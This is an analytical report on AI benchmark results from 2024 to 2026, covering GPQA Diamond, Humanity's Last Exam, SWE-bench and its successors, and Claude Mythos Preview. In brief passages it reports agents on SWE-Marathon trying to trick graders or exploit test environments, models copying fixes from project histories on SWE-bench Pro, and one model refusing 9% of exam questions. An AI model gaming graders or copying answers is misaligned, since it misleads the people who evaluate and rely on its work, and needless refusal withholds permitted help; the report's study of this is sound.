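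Voting added 9 points to o1's score on the AIME but less than one on GPQA Diamond. Voting removes random errors. If a model finds the right answer in 40% of its attempts and scatters its errors over many different numbers, the right answer will win almost every vote. If it makes the same mistake in the other 60%, the mistake will almost always win. Missing or false knowledge produces repeated mistakes, so o1's remaining failures on GPQA Diamond were probably mostly of that kind.

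The number of attempts per question also affects how o3's first scores compare with o1's. When OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024, months before releasing it, it reported 87.7% on GPQA Diamond and 96.7% on the AIME. The o1 scores shown beside them, 78.0% and 83.3%, came from voting across multiple attempts. The released version of o3, with one attempt per question, scored 4 to 5 points lower than the announced one. When both models had a single attempt, o3 scored 6 points higher than o1 on GPQA Diamond and 17 points higher on the AIME.

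### GPQA Diamond fills up

Within 18 months of o1-preview's release, developers had published GPQA Diamond scores close to the maximum for models the public could use.

| Date | Model | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 59.4% |
| September 2024 | o1-preview | 73.3% |
| March 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84.0% |
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 91.9% |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 93.2% |
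| March 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 94.4% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 96.0% |

The best score on GPQA Diamond rose by more than 32 points in the 17 months to November 2025, but by only 4 in the next ten months. Models kept improving. In Epoch AI's data, GPT-5.4 Pro scored 3.5 points higher than GPT-5.2 Pro on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which is about three months of progress at the recent rate. Its GPQA Diamond score was 1.2 points higher, a difference of two to three questions.

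The gap between developers also shrank. OpenAI led by 14 points in September 2024 but by only half a point in December 2025, when GPT-5.2 scored 92.4% and Gemini 3 Pro 91.9% in a comparison by Overchat AI, which sells access to several models. The following spring, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic reported top scores of 94.4%, 94.3% and 94.2% for their public models, a difference of less than half a question.

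At this level, the ranking on GPQA Diamond is a poor guide to which model is better. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash at 95.3% on the test and Claude Fable 5.1 at 93.7%. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests command-line work, Fable 5.1 leads by 55.8% to 19.1%. Extra thinking also no longer helps much on GPQA Diamond. When Artificial Analysis tested GPT-6 Astra at its two highest effort settings, the model scored 96.1% at the higher setting and 96.3% at the lower one. Anthropic already regarded the test as saturated in June 2026, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

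### Humanity's Last Exam

Reasoning models led on Humanity's Last Exam from its launch in January 2025, though all scores were low. Phan and colleagues measured 2.7% for GPT-4o, 4.1% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 4.6% for Gemini 1.5 Pro, none of which is a reasoning model. Among the reasoning models, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking scored 6.6% and o1 scored 8.0%, while DeepSeek-R1 scored 8.5% and o3-mini 13.4% on the text-only questions. The exam's organisers warned against reading much into small differences near zero. The reasoning models also wrote far more text per question than the others.

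Within weeks, in February 2025, OpenAI reported a score of 26.6% for deep research, a version of o3 that it had trained to search the web and run code. This was more than three times o1's score. o3 itself, released that April, scored 20.3% without tools and 24.9% with them. The better model therefore accounted for 12 of the 17 points between o1 and o3 with tools, and the tools accounted for fewer than 5.

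| Date | Model | Without tools | With tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | o1 | 8.0% | – |
| April 2025 | o3 | 20.3% | 24.9% |
| July 2025 | Grok 4 Heavy | – | 44.4% |
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 37.5% | 45.8% |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 40.0% | 53.1% |
| March 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | – | 58.7% |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview (held back) | 56.8% | 64.7% |
| September 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 60.9% | 65.0% |
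| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | – | 74.2% |

The exam's organisers measured o1's score. The developers reported the other figures, and AI Stats, a site that tracks benchmark scores, and GMagazine collected some of them. Grok 4 Heavy, from Elon Musk's company xAI, runs several agents on a question at once, so its score reflects more computation than a single chain of thought.

In January 2025, Phan and colleagues thought it plausible that a model would pass 50% by the end of the year. None of the models in the table passed 50% without tools until 2026. However, xAI reported that Grok 4 Heavy scored 50.7% on the text-only questions when it used tools, so the forecast was about right for models that could search.

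Among the Anthropic models in the table with scores both with and without tools, each successive model has benefited less from tools. Tools added 13 points for Opus 4.6, 8 for Mythos Preview and 4 for Fable 5.1. Stronger models probably already know more of what a search would find, and searching can't help with questions whose official answers are wrong. The trend may not have continued with Fable 5.2, whose score with tools rose sharply. Scores with tools may also overstate ability, because the questions are public and a model with web access might come across an answer instead of working it out.

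Independent results are lower because they come from a different setup. In August 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Humanity's Last Exam Benchmark Leaderboard* ranked Claude Fable 5 first with 55.5%, ahead of Claude Opus 5 with 54.9%, based on one attempt at each of 2,158 text-only questions. The gap of 0.6 points, or about 13 questions, is within its 3-point margin of error. Some of Fable 5's answers also came from Opus 4.8. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5 refused 9% of the exam's questions in an earlier run.

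Humanity's Last Exam still separates the best models, unlike GPQA Diamond. In OpenAI's September table, scores on the exam with tools run from 57.2% for GPT-6 Astra to 65.0% for Fable 5.1, a range of about 8 points, while the same models' GPQA Diamond scores differ by less than 4. GPT-6 Astra ranks last of these models on Humanity's Last Exam despite ranking first on GPQA Diamond. One likely reason is that the exam tests more obscure facts. On HLE-Diamond, the refined version, GPT-6 Astra matched Claude Opus 5.5 on the reasoning questions and fell behind only on the knowledge questions.

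### Training or thinking time?

OpenAI trained o1 in a new way and also ran it with the maximum thinking time, so comparing its scores with GPT-4o's doesn't show how much each change contributed. Other results help to separate the two effects.

Giving GPT-4o more computation without the new training raised its scores only slightly. Taking the most common answer from 64 attempts used 64 times as much computation per question, but raised its AIME score by only 4 points and its GPQA Diamond score by less than 6. A single attempt by o1 still beat GPT-4o's voted answers by 61 points on AIME and 21 on GPQA Diamond. Voting is a crude way to use extra computation, and a better method might have raised GPT-4o's scores more, but it would have had to be far better than voting to match o1.

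The new training also raised scores fairly little when models answered without thinking time. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, was a single model that could answer either directly or after a long chain of thought. The table compares Anthropic's figures for both modes with those for the model's predecessor, the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

| Model and mode | GPQA Diamond | AIME 2024 |
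|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 65.0% | 16.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, direct answer | 68.0% | 23.3% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, long chain of thought | 78.2% | 61.3% |

About three quarters of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's gain on GPQA Diamond, and more than four fifths of its gain on the AIME, appeared only when it used a long chain of thought. Training contributed to this part of the gain too, because Anthropic had trained the model to make good use of a long chain of thought. GPT-4o's small gain from extra computation suggests that models without such training benefit less. Training and extra computation multiply each other's effect, so the jump can't be divided into fixed shares for each.

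DeepSeek's models show that the jump did not require a better base model. R1 scores 6.6 points higher on the ECI than DeepSeek-V3, the base model it was built on. OpenAI gained a similar 6.7 points in the five weeks between the August 2024 version of GPT-4o and o1-preview. Models without trained reasoning needed more than a year to gain as much. Both gains are estimates, uncertain by several points, and OpenAI has not disclosed which base model o1-preview used.

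### Why physics gained more than biology

The gains were uneven. From GPT-4o to o1, the score on MATH, a set of contest problems, rose from 60.3% to 94.8%. In simulated Codeforces programming contests, GPT-4o ranked in the 11th percentile of human competitors and o1 in the 89th. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, the score rose only about 3 points, though GPT-4o's 88.0% had left little room for improvement. Human raters preferred o1-preview to GPT-4o for data analysis, coding and mathematics, but not for some writing and language tasks.

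The usual explanation is that reinforcement learning needs answers that a program can check, and these are almost unlimited in mathematics and programming but unavailable for essays. This explains the raters' preferences well, but not the differences between subjects within GPQA Diamond, where every question has four options and one official answer. OpenAI reports the results by subject, and readers can infer the number of questions in each subject from the voting scores.

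| Subject | Questions | GPT-4o | o1 | Gain in points | Log-odds gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physics | 86 | 59.5% | 92.8% | 33.3 | 2.17 |
| Chemistry | 93 | 40.2% | 64.7% | 24.5 | 1.00 |
| Biology | 19 | 61.6% | 69.2% | 7.6 | 0.34 |

The biology figure is weak evidence, because a gain of 7.6 points on 19 questions is between one and two questions. The contrast between physics and chemistry is stronger evidence. Many physics questions can be answered by calculating from a few well-known laws, so practice at mathematics helps with them. Chemistry questions more often depend on knowing how particular substances react, and a model that doesn't know this usually can't work it out by thinking for longer. The gains therefore seem to depend on whether a question can be answered by a long derivation, as well as on whether the answer can be checked during training.

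Two other tests support this. ARC-AGI's visual puzzles have answers that a program can check, yet o1 did only modestly on them. ARC Prize, which tested o1 with the same harness it had used for earlier models, asked why these results contrasted with o1's results in mathematics and programming. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on simple tasks, such as counting the mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. A chain of thought cannot recover a detail that the model failed to see, and extra reasoning helped far less with visual perception than with text and symbols.

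### New ability or old ability made reliable?

A model might solve more problems after reinforcement learning because it has learned something new, or because it now does reliably what it could already do occasionally. Benchmark scores based on one attempt per question don't distinguish between these explanations. If a base model solves a problem in 2% of its attempts and training raises this to 70%, the expected score on that problem rises by 68 percentage points. But the base model already had a 73% chance of solving the problem at least once in 64 attempts, and a 99% chance in 256 attempts.

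OpenAI trained a version of o1 further for programming and entered it in the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics under the contest's limit of 50 submissions per problem. The model scored 213 points with a good method for choosing which programs to submit. Choosing at random would have scored 156 on average. When OpenAI allowed 10,000 submissions, the same model scored 362, above the threshold for a gold medal. It could already write programs good enough for gold, but it wrote them too rarely and could not identify them well enough to win within the contest's limit.

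*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (Yue et al., 2025) tested this on open-weight models. The researchers gave each model many attempts at every problem and counted the problem as solved if any attempt was correct. The models trained with reinforcement learning did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them when each had tens or hundreds of attempts. These results suggest that the training made correct solutions more frequent but narrowed the range of problems the model could solve at all.

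*Spurious Rewards* (Shao and colleagues, 2025) provides similar evidence for one family of models. Reinforcement learning with correct rewards raised the score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small mathematics model from Alibaba, by 29 points on a set of contest problems. Random rewards raised it by 21 points. Because random rewards carry no information about mathematics, most of that gain must have come from something the model already had. Random rewards mostly failed to help models from other families, such as Llama, so the result is weak evidence about reinforcement learning in general.

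In *ProRL* (2025), Liu and colleagues at Nvidia reached a different result by training for longer. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for more than 2,000 steps on mathematics, programming, science and logic puzzles. The trained model solved some tasks that the starting model had failed in every attempt, and it improved most where the starting model had been weakest. This suggests that long training on varied problems can add new abilities, while short training on familiar problems may mainly make existing abilities more reliable. All three studies used models far smaller than o1, and nobody outside the leading laboratories can repeat the experiment on a frontier model.

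Greater reliability is a more likely explanation than new skills for at least the largest part of the 2024 jump. DeepSeek's base model solved 15.6% of the AIME problems before reinforcement learning began, and that training cost little compared with training the base model. Such a short stage is much more likely to have made existing skills reliable than to have taught the model most of contest mathematics from scratch.

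This explanation fits the models of 2026 less well. GPT-6 Astra helped to prove that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers differ by at most 186, improving on the previous best bound of 240, so it can contribute to results that were not in its training text. But OpenAI attributes the model to advances in both pre-training and reinforcement learning, and has not published a comparison that separates their effects.

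## How did models go from failing SWE-bench to solving most of it?

Claude 2 solved 1.96% of the original SWE-bench in October 2023. By early 2026, several models solved about 80% of SWE-bench Verified, a screened subset of 500 tasks. Part of that rise came from changing the test. When OpenAI introduced the subset in August 2024, GPT-4o, in a harness called Agentless, solved 16% of the original tasks and 33.2% of the Verified ones. Scores were also higher on Verified among tasks of similar estimated difficulty, so removing impossible tasks probably raised scores more than a shift towards easy ones did.

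The rest of the rise had three causes: better harnesses, reinforcement learning on code, and stronger base models.

### The record on the original test and on Verified

In 2023, models could not explore the code they had to repair. Jimenez and colleagues used a search program to pick files whose words matched the issue, and the model wrote its patch from those files in a single response. When the selected files were limited to 27,000 tokens, they included none of the relevant ones in almost half of the tasks. Even when given the right files, Claude 2 solved only 4.8% of the tasks, and it solved 5.9% when it saw little more than the lines that needed changing.

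Scores began to rise in the spring of 2024 with agents, which can run commands and react to the results. *SWE-agent* (Yang, Jimenez and colleagues, 2024) reached 12.5% on the original test with GPT-4 Turbo. By August the best agents solved 20%. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a textbook, reports best results of about 30% for 2024–2025. By then most developers reported scores on the Verified subset instead, so the well-known high scores all come from that subset.

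| Date | Model | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | GPT-4o | 33.2% |
| October 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (upgraded) | 49.0% |
| February 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 63.7% |
| April 2025 | o3 | 69.1% |
| May 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4 | 72.7% |
| August 2025 | Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.5% |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | 74.9% |
| September 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77.2% |
| November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 80.9% |
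| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 81.4% |

The developers reported all of these scores. Keenable's *In fifteen months, Claude went from fixing one in five GitHub issues* compiles the Claude scores from Anthropic's announcements. The o3 score comes from CyberInsider, and the GPT-5 score comes from OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* (2025).

Small differences in the table mean little. GPT-5's 74.9% covers only 477 of the 500 tasks, according to Epoch AI, because developers often left out tasks that did not run reliably on their machines. If OpenAI had counted the other 23 as failures, the score would have been 71.5%. That would be too harsh, but the 3.4-point difference is large enough to make GPT-5's 0.4-point lead over Opus 4.1 meaningless. Opus 4.6 scored 81.4% with a modified prompt, but Anthropic lists it at 80.8% in its comparison with Claude Mythos Preview.

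### One model in three harnesses

GPT-4 Turbo is the clearest case of a harness raising a score, because Yang and colleagues ran it in three different harnesses. They used SWE-bench Lite, a more self-contained subset of 300 tasks from the original test.

| Harness | What the model can do | SWE-bench Lite | Average cost of a solved task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | Write one patch from files that a search program chose | 2.7% | $0.13 |
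| Plain shell | Run ordinary Linux commands and see the results | 11.0% | $1.46 |
| SWE-agent | Also use commands designed for language models | 18.0% | $1.67 |

The first step let the model look around, try something and correct it. The second replaced awkward tools with better ones. SWE-agent shows 100 lines of a file at a time and lets the model replace a range of lines with one command. If an edit would introduce a syntax error, SWE-agent discards it and shows a message explaining the problem. The two steps added a similar number of points, but the first raised the log-odds by 1.5 and the second by 0.6.

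Without the editing command, the score fell from 18.0% to 10.3%. But adding a tool could also lower the score. With a search tool that showed matches one by one, as a human's code editor does, the model scored 12.0%, compared with 15.7% with no search tool. It tended to go through every match until it ran out of budget or room in its context window.

On the full original test, GPT-4 Turbo scored 1.3% with retrieval and 12.5% with the SWE-agent harness. That gain is 2.4 in log-odds, more than twice what Mythos Preview gained over Opus 4.6 on SWE-bench Pro, and it required no change to the model. Claude 3 Opus scored higher than GPT-4 Turbo with retrieval (3.8% to 1.3%) but lower with SWE-agent (10.5% to 12.5%), possibly because Yang and colleagues had developed SWE-agent with GPT-4 Turbo.

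Harnesses still mattered later, though less. In December 2024, *OpenHands CodeAct v2.1 v/s Tools + Claude 3.5 Sonnet* (Ganhotra, 2024) found that two different harnesses using the same version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked third and ninth on the Verified leaderboard. The makers of the coding tool Trae reported 70.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in their own harness, 7 points above the score in the table.

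Meanwhile, the simplest harnesses became good enough to achieve high scores. Anthropic gave the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet only a prompt, a tool for running commands and a tool for editing files, and let it choose its own steps. It scored 49%, against a previous record of 45%. In July 2025 the SWE-bench team reported 65% on Verified with mini-SWE-agent, a harness of 100 lines of Python. That harness is close to the plain shell in which GPT-4 Turbo had solved 11% of the Lite tasks a year earlier, so most of the difference must have come from the models.

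### Reinforcement learning on code

Developers can also train models on tasks built the way SWE-bench's are. They set up a container with an isolated copy of a project as it stood before a fix, and have the model attempt the repair several times. They then run the project's tests on each attempt and reinforce the attempts that pass. Deng and colleagues cite earlier work by members of their team that used such tasks for both reinforcement learning and evaluation.

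Training models to imitate human fixes had not been enough. Jimenez and colleagues trained SWE-Llama, an open-weight model, on issues and their fixes from 37 other projects, and it solved only 0.7% of the original test. A finished fix does not show how the programmer found the faulty file or which ideas failed first. A model that learns from its own attempts gets practice at finding the file and at moving on from ideas that fail.

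This kind of training could hardly have worked on the models of 2023. With the method DeepSeek used for R1, a model learns nothing from a task if all its attempts fail. Suppose all tasks are equally hard and the model makes 16 attempts at each. A model that succeeds on 2% of attempts will fail all 16 on 72% of the tasks, while one that succeeds on 33% will fail all 16 on about 0.2% of them. Better harnesses and base models therefore probably had to come first, which makes the three causes hard to separate.

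No leading developer has published a comparison that isolates the effect of this training, so the evidence is indirect. The best evidence comes from DeepSeek's R1, which had little reinforcement learning on software engineering. It became far better at mathematics than its base model but not much better at repairing software, so training on reasoning in general was evidently not enough.

Anthropic's models fit the same pattern. *Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Code* explains that Anthropic had optimised the model somewhat less for mathematics and programming contests and more for the tasks businesses have. The Verified score rose by 15 points in four months, although other changes to the model must have contributed. Anthropic had also noticed that the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet corrected itself more often than older models and tried several solutions instead of repeating one mistake. According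 to *The Hitchhiker's Guide*, reinforcement learning on such tasks teaches exploration and planning as well as writing code. If so, the training taught the model to do some of the work that harness designers used to do.

A model learns little from a long repair with this method, because a single pass or fail at the end doesn't show which of a hundred steps helped. *SWE-TRACE* (2026) addresses this by using a second model to rate the intermediate steps against a rubric.

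### Stronger base models

The clearest evidence for better base models comes from the 2023 set-up, where results did not depend on skill at using tools. Claude 2 solved 45 of the 2,294 original tasks. Claude 3 Opus, released about eight months later, solved 87, nearly twice as many, with the same kind of search and a single patch per task. But 96% of the tasks remained unsolved, so a better base model alone was far from enough.

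Later comparisons show larger gains, but they don't separate the effect of the base model from that of its training. Deng and colleagues ran GPT-4o and GPT-5 on SWE-bench Pro in the same harness, with at most 50 steps and $2 per task. GPT-4o solved 4.9% and GPT-5 solved 25.9%, a gain of 1.9 in log-odds. On the original SWE-bench, a better harness had raised GPT-4 Turbo's score by 2.4 in log-odds. The same improvement in ability may change log-odds by different amounts on the two tests, so the gains are only roughly comparable, but harnesses and models both seem to have made a large difference.

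### Did progress slow down at 75%?

The best SWE-bench Verified score rose by 26 points in the nine and a half months before GPT-5's release in August 2025, but by only 6 points in the six months after it, from 74.9% to 80.9%. A one-point gain represents more progress near the top of a test, but the rate of improvement in log-odds, which accounts for this, also fell by half, from 0.12 to 0.06 a month.

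Faulty tasks could account for the whole slowdown. If no model could solve the 82 tasks that OpenAI's audit found faulty, GPT-5 solved 90% of the remaining tasks and Opus 4.5 solved 97%. Under that assumption, progress would have been slightly faster after August 2025 (0.21 a month) than before (0.19).

This is the extreme case. GPT-5.2 solved, perhaps from memory, some of the tasks that OpenAI's reviewers considered almost impossible, so the true rate is probably between the two calculated rates. Either way, the smaller gain in points is poor evidence that coding ability was levelling off.

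Scores stayed close together for some months. Steel.dev's leaderboard lists Gemini 3.1 Pro at 80.6%, GPT-5.2 at 80.0% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 at 79.6%. It also lists three open-weight models, Kimi K2.6, MiniMax M2.5 and GLM-5.2, at between 80.0% and 80.2%. Mythos Preview then reached 93.9% in April 2026.

### SWE-bench Pro: from 23% to 80% in eight months

Progress on the harder successor looks much faster, but the reported starting score may understate what models could do at the time. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that frontier models went from 23.3% to 80.3% on the public tasks in eight months. The 23.3% appears to be GPT-5's score at medium effort with a limit of $2 per task. At high effort and without that limit, the same model scored 41.8%.

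| Date | Model | SWE-bench Pro | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | GPT-5, medium effort | 23.3% | Common harness, $2 limit |
| September 2025 | GPT-5, high effort | 41.8% | Common harness |
| Autumn 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 43.6% | Common harness |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 53.4% | Developer's figure |
| March 2026 | GPT-5.4 | 57.7% | Developer's figure |
| April 2026 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 64.3% | Developer's figure |
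| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview (held back) | 77.8% | Developer's figure |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 80.0% | Developer's figure |
| June 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 (selected partners only) | 80.3% | Developer's figure |

The score for Opus 4.7 comes from Daily AI Bites' *Claude Opus 4.7*. If we start from Sonnet 4.5's 43.6%, the rise to 80.3% is 37 points rather than 57. Even 37 points may overstate the models' improvement, because the early scores come from one shared harness with a 50-step limit, while developers chose their own conditions for the later scores.

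The $2 limit also distorted comparisons between models. At high effort, GPT-5 led Claude Sonnet 4 by 25.9% to 17.6% under the limit. Without it, Sonnet 4 was slightly ahead, at 42.7% to 41.8%. More than half of Sonnet 4's failed runs under the limit ended without a submitted patch.

SWE-bench Pro scores also depend on help a programmer at work may not get. When Deng and colleagues withheld the written requirements and the names of the functions the tests call, GPT-5's score under the $2 limit fell from 25.9% to 8.4%. Some of the failed solutions worked but didn't use the function names the tests expected.

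By July 2026 OpenAI had audited Pro as well and withdrawn its recommendation. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspicious. AI agents with a human reviewer then judged 200 of them broken, and a separate group of software engineers, five to a task, judged 249 broken. Most of the broken tasks had the same kinds of faults as those in Verified, such as tests that demand an unstated detail. Others had tests so lenient that they accepted incomplete fixes. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, an earlier independent audit of the whole set, estimated that 15–24% of the tasks were unsolvable.

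The top score is hard to reconcile with these findings. A model that scores 80.3% has passed 587 tasks. By the engineers' count, only 482 tasks are sound and about 69 others are flawed mainly because they are too lenient, so the model must have passed at least 36 tasks that are too strict or misleading. By the agents' count, the minimum is 26. A capable model can guess some unstated details from a project's conventions. It can also remember the human fix or look it up. Artificial Analysis had already dropped Pro from its rankings because some models copied solutions from the projects' stored histories, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

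The models did improve a great deal during these months, but the exact size of the gain on Pro is uncertain.

### Would a maintainer accept the code?

Useful code has to pass its tests, but a project's maintainers also have to read it, understand it and look after it for years. METR recruited four maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) to review 296 patches by five models, from the first Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The maintainers didn't know whether a human or an AI had written each patch. All the AI patches in the main analysis had passed the automated grader.

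Maintainers don't always agree, so METR also gave them 47 human patches that the projects had already accepted, and they approved only 68%. METR therefore expressed each model's approval rate as a share of 68%, so 34% approval counts as 50%. Even on this more generous scale, the models scored 24 points lower with the maintainers than with the grader. The maintainers would have rejected about half of the patches that passed the tests.

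The reasons ranged from poor style to code that broke something else or did not fix the problem. Newer Claude models had fewer of the serious faults, and much of the improvement from Opus 4 to Sonnet 4.5 was in code quality. GPT-5 scored about as well as the Anthropic models on the tests, but its code quality was clearly worse.

METR does not conclude that the models were incapable of acceptable work. The models had one attempt and no feedback, while a human contributor usually revises a patch after review. Better instructions might also have prevented many of the rejections. It is unclear whether the gap between test scores and maintainer approval is growing. Across all five models, approval rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, but the difference was no longer statistically significant when METR left out GPT-5, which had not set a record.

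Several newer benchmarks grade this kind of quality directly. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes 150 tasks from the coding company Cognition. Maintainers of 36 open-source projects wrote the tasks, spending more than 40 hours on each. They also listed the faults that would make them refuse a patch. A patch with any of these faults scores zero, and other patches earn points for qualities such as readability.

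Some of the checks are automatic. One requires the model to write tests that fail on the old code, because a test that passes before the repair doesn't show that the repair worked. Another rejects patches that change unrelated files. If a correct solution uses an unexpected function name, a language model adapts the hidden tests to it, which avoids one of the main faults of SWE-bench.

In one task, the model must send all of a program's warnings through a new function, LOG_WARNING. Claude Opus 4.8 sent only the first line of a long warning through it and wrote the rest directly to the error output. The user sees the same text either way, but the maintainer still counts this as a reason to reject the patch, because the warning would be split between two places if someone later changed where LOG_WARNING writes.

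FrontierCode measures whether a patch meets the written standards of one project's maintainer, which is closer to real work than a test suite but also more subjective. Not every programmer would insist on those standards, and METR's 68% suggests that maintainers differ widely. In June 2026, Opus 4.8 scored 51.8% on the full set and 13.4% on the 50 hardest tasks. GPT-5.5 scored 6.3% on the hardest tasks and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 4.7%.

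### The coding tests of late 2026

Cognition released FrontierCode 2.0, a set of 132 private tasks, in October 2026. Artificial Analysis ran each task three times and gives the benchmark the largest weight of any coding test in its index. Claude Opus 5.5 leads with 46%, followed by GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5.5, all with 42%. The 4-point lead is about five tasks. With only 132 tasks, the margin of error is roughly 12 points, so the test does not show which of the four is best.

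On Terminal-Bench 4.0, the other coding test in the index, the top score is 67%. Other new tests use much longer tasks. *SWE-Marathon* (2026) has only 20 tasks, but an average attempt takes 27 million tokens. In June 2026, the leading agents solved fewer than 30% of the tasks. Agents tried to trick the grader or exploit the test environment in 13.8% of attempts. The SWE-bench team's ProgramBench, released in May 2026, requires models to write whole programs from scratch.

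Earlier in the year, open-weight models were level with GPT-5.2 on SWE-bench Verified, but FrontierCode 2.0 separates the leaders from the best open-weight model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. It scores 28%, 18 points behind Opus 5.5, a gap well outside the margin of error.

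## How far did Claude Mythos Preview stand above the models the public could use?

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. Its improvement over Anthropic's earlier models looks like six months or more of progress in two months. It was probably one to three months ahead of the trend for all developers' public models. OpenAI released a model with a similar overall score 16 days after the announcement.

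### Results against three public models

In the system card, Anthropic compared Mythos Preview with Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Three of the tests have not appeared earlier in this report. The 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad requires written proofs. In GraphWalks, the model traces paths through a network of linked points that takes up as many as a million tokens. In OSWorld, the model uses a mouse and keyboard to do everyday computer tasks, such as editing documents.

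| Test | Mythos Preview | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Points ahead of Opus 4.6 | Points ahead of the best of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 93.9% | 80.8% | – | 80.6% | 13.1 | 13.1 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 77.8% | 53.4% | 57.7% | 54.2% | 24.4 | 20.1 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 82.0% | 65.4% | 75.1% | 68.5% | 16.6 | 6.9 |
| GPQA Diamond | 94.5% | 91.3% | 92.8% | 94.3% | 3.2 | 0.2 |
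| Humanity's Last Exam, no tools | 56.8% | 40.0% | 39.8% | 44.4% | 16.8 | 12.4 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | 64.7% | 53.1% | 52.1% | 51.4% | 11.6 | 11.6 |
| Mathematical Olympiad 2026 | 97.6% | 42.3% | 95.2% | 74.4% | 55.3 | 2.4 |
| GraphWalks | 80.0% | 38.7% | 21.4% | – | 41.3 | 41.3 |
| OSWorld | 79.6% | 72.7% | 75.0% | – | 6.9 | 4.6 |

The choice of rival matters most on the Mathematical Olympiad, which has six problems worth seven marks each. The percentages correspond to about 41 of 42 marks for Mythos Preview, 40 for GPT-5.4, 31 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 18 for Opus 4.6. Anthropic's best score therefore rose by 55 percentage points, but Mythos Preview finished only about one mark ahead of GPT-5.4, which anyone could already use. The contrast also holds in log-odds, where Mythos Preview leads Opus 4.6 by 4.0 and GPT-5.4 by 0.7.

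Even that one-mark difference is doubtful, because grading proofs partly depends on judgement. Anthropic had Gemini 3.1 Pro rewrite each proof in a neutral style. Three models then graded it, and the lowest grade counted. Two of the graders were Anthropic models, though the third, Gemini, found no fault in 58 of the 60 solutions. Opus 4.6 scored 42.3% by this method, but 47.0% when graded by MathArena, a site that tests AI models on mathematics contests. That 4.7-point difference between two scores for the same model is twice the gap between Mythos Preview and GPT-5.4.

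On Terminal-Bench 2.0, the gap depends on the harness and the time limit. OpenAI had obtained GPT-5.4's 75.1% with a specialised harness. Anthropic also suspected that the time limits were lowering scores, since a model that thinks for a long time can run out of time on a task it could solve. Anthropic repeated the test with corrected tasks and a limit of four hours, about four times the original. Mythos Preview scored 92.1% and GPT-5.4, in OpenAI's Codex harness, scored 75.3%, which made the lead 17 points instead of 7.

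Anthropic's comparison also left out some strong public results. GPT-5.4 Pro had scored 58.7% on Humanity's Last Exam with tools in March, so Mythos Preview's lead over the public state of the art was 6 points, not 12. *How good is Mythos?*, an independent analysis from May 2026, puts the previous record on the exam without tools at 46.4%, which reduces the lead without tools from 12 points to 10.

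Mythos Preview did not have a clear lead on every benchmark. On MMMLU, which tests general knowledge in 14 languages other than English, it scored 92.7%, and Anthropic lists Gemini 3.1 Pro at between 92.6% and 93.6%. On BrowseComp, which tests finding obscure facts on the web, it scored 86.9%, only about 3 points above Opus 4.6's 83.7%, but it used about a fifth as many tokens per task (226,000 compared with 1.11 million).

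Some of Mythos Preview's leads ended within weeks. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.5 Pro on 23 April. According to *How good is Mythos?*, GPT-5.5 scored 82.7% on Terminal-Bench 2.0 and GPT-5.5 Pro scored 90.1% on BrowseComp, both above Mythos Preview. On other tests, the lead lasted until June. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.8 on 28 May. R&D World lists GPT-5.5 at 58.6% on SWE-bench Pro and Opus 4.8 at 69.2%, almost 9 points below Mythos Preview. On Humanity's Last Exam without tools, Opus 4.8 was 7 points behind and GPT-5.5 was 15 points behind.

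### Had the model seen the answers?

Anthropic removes benchmark questions from its training data but still found signs that Mythos Preview had memorised some SWE-bench solutions. In one task, the model devised, built and tested its own fix, then reproduced the exact helper functions from the human fix.

To find out how much this mattered, Anthropic had a Claude model compare each patch with the human fix and estimate the probability that the patch was memorized. Identical code or unusual comments raised the estimate, unless any competent programmer would have written the same thing. A simpler program looked for long comments copied word for word. If either check flagged even one attempt at a task, Anthropic dropped the task for all the models.

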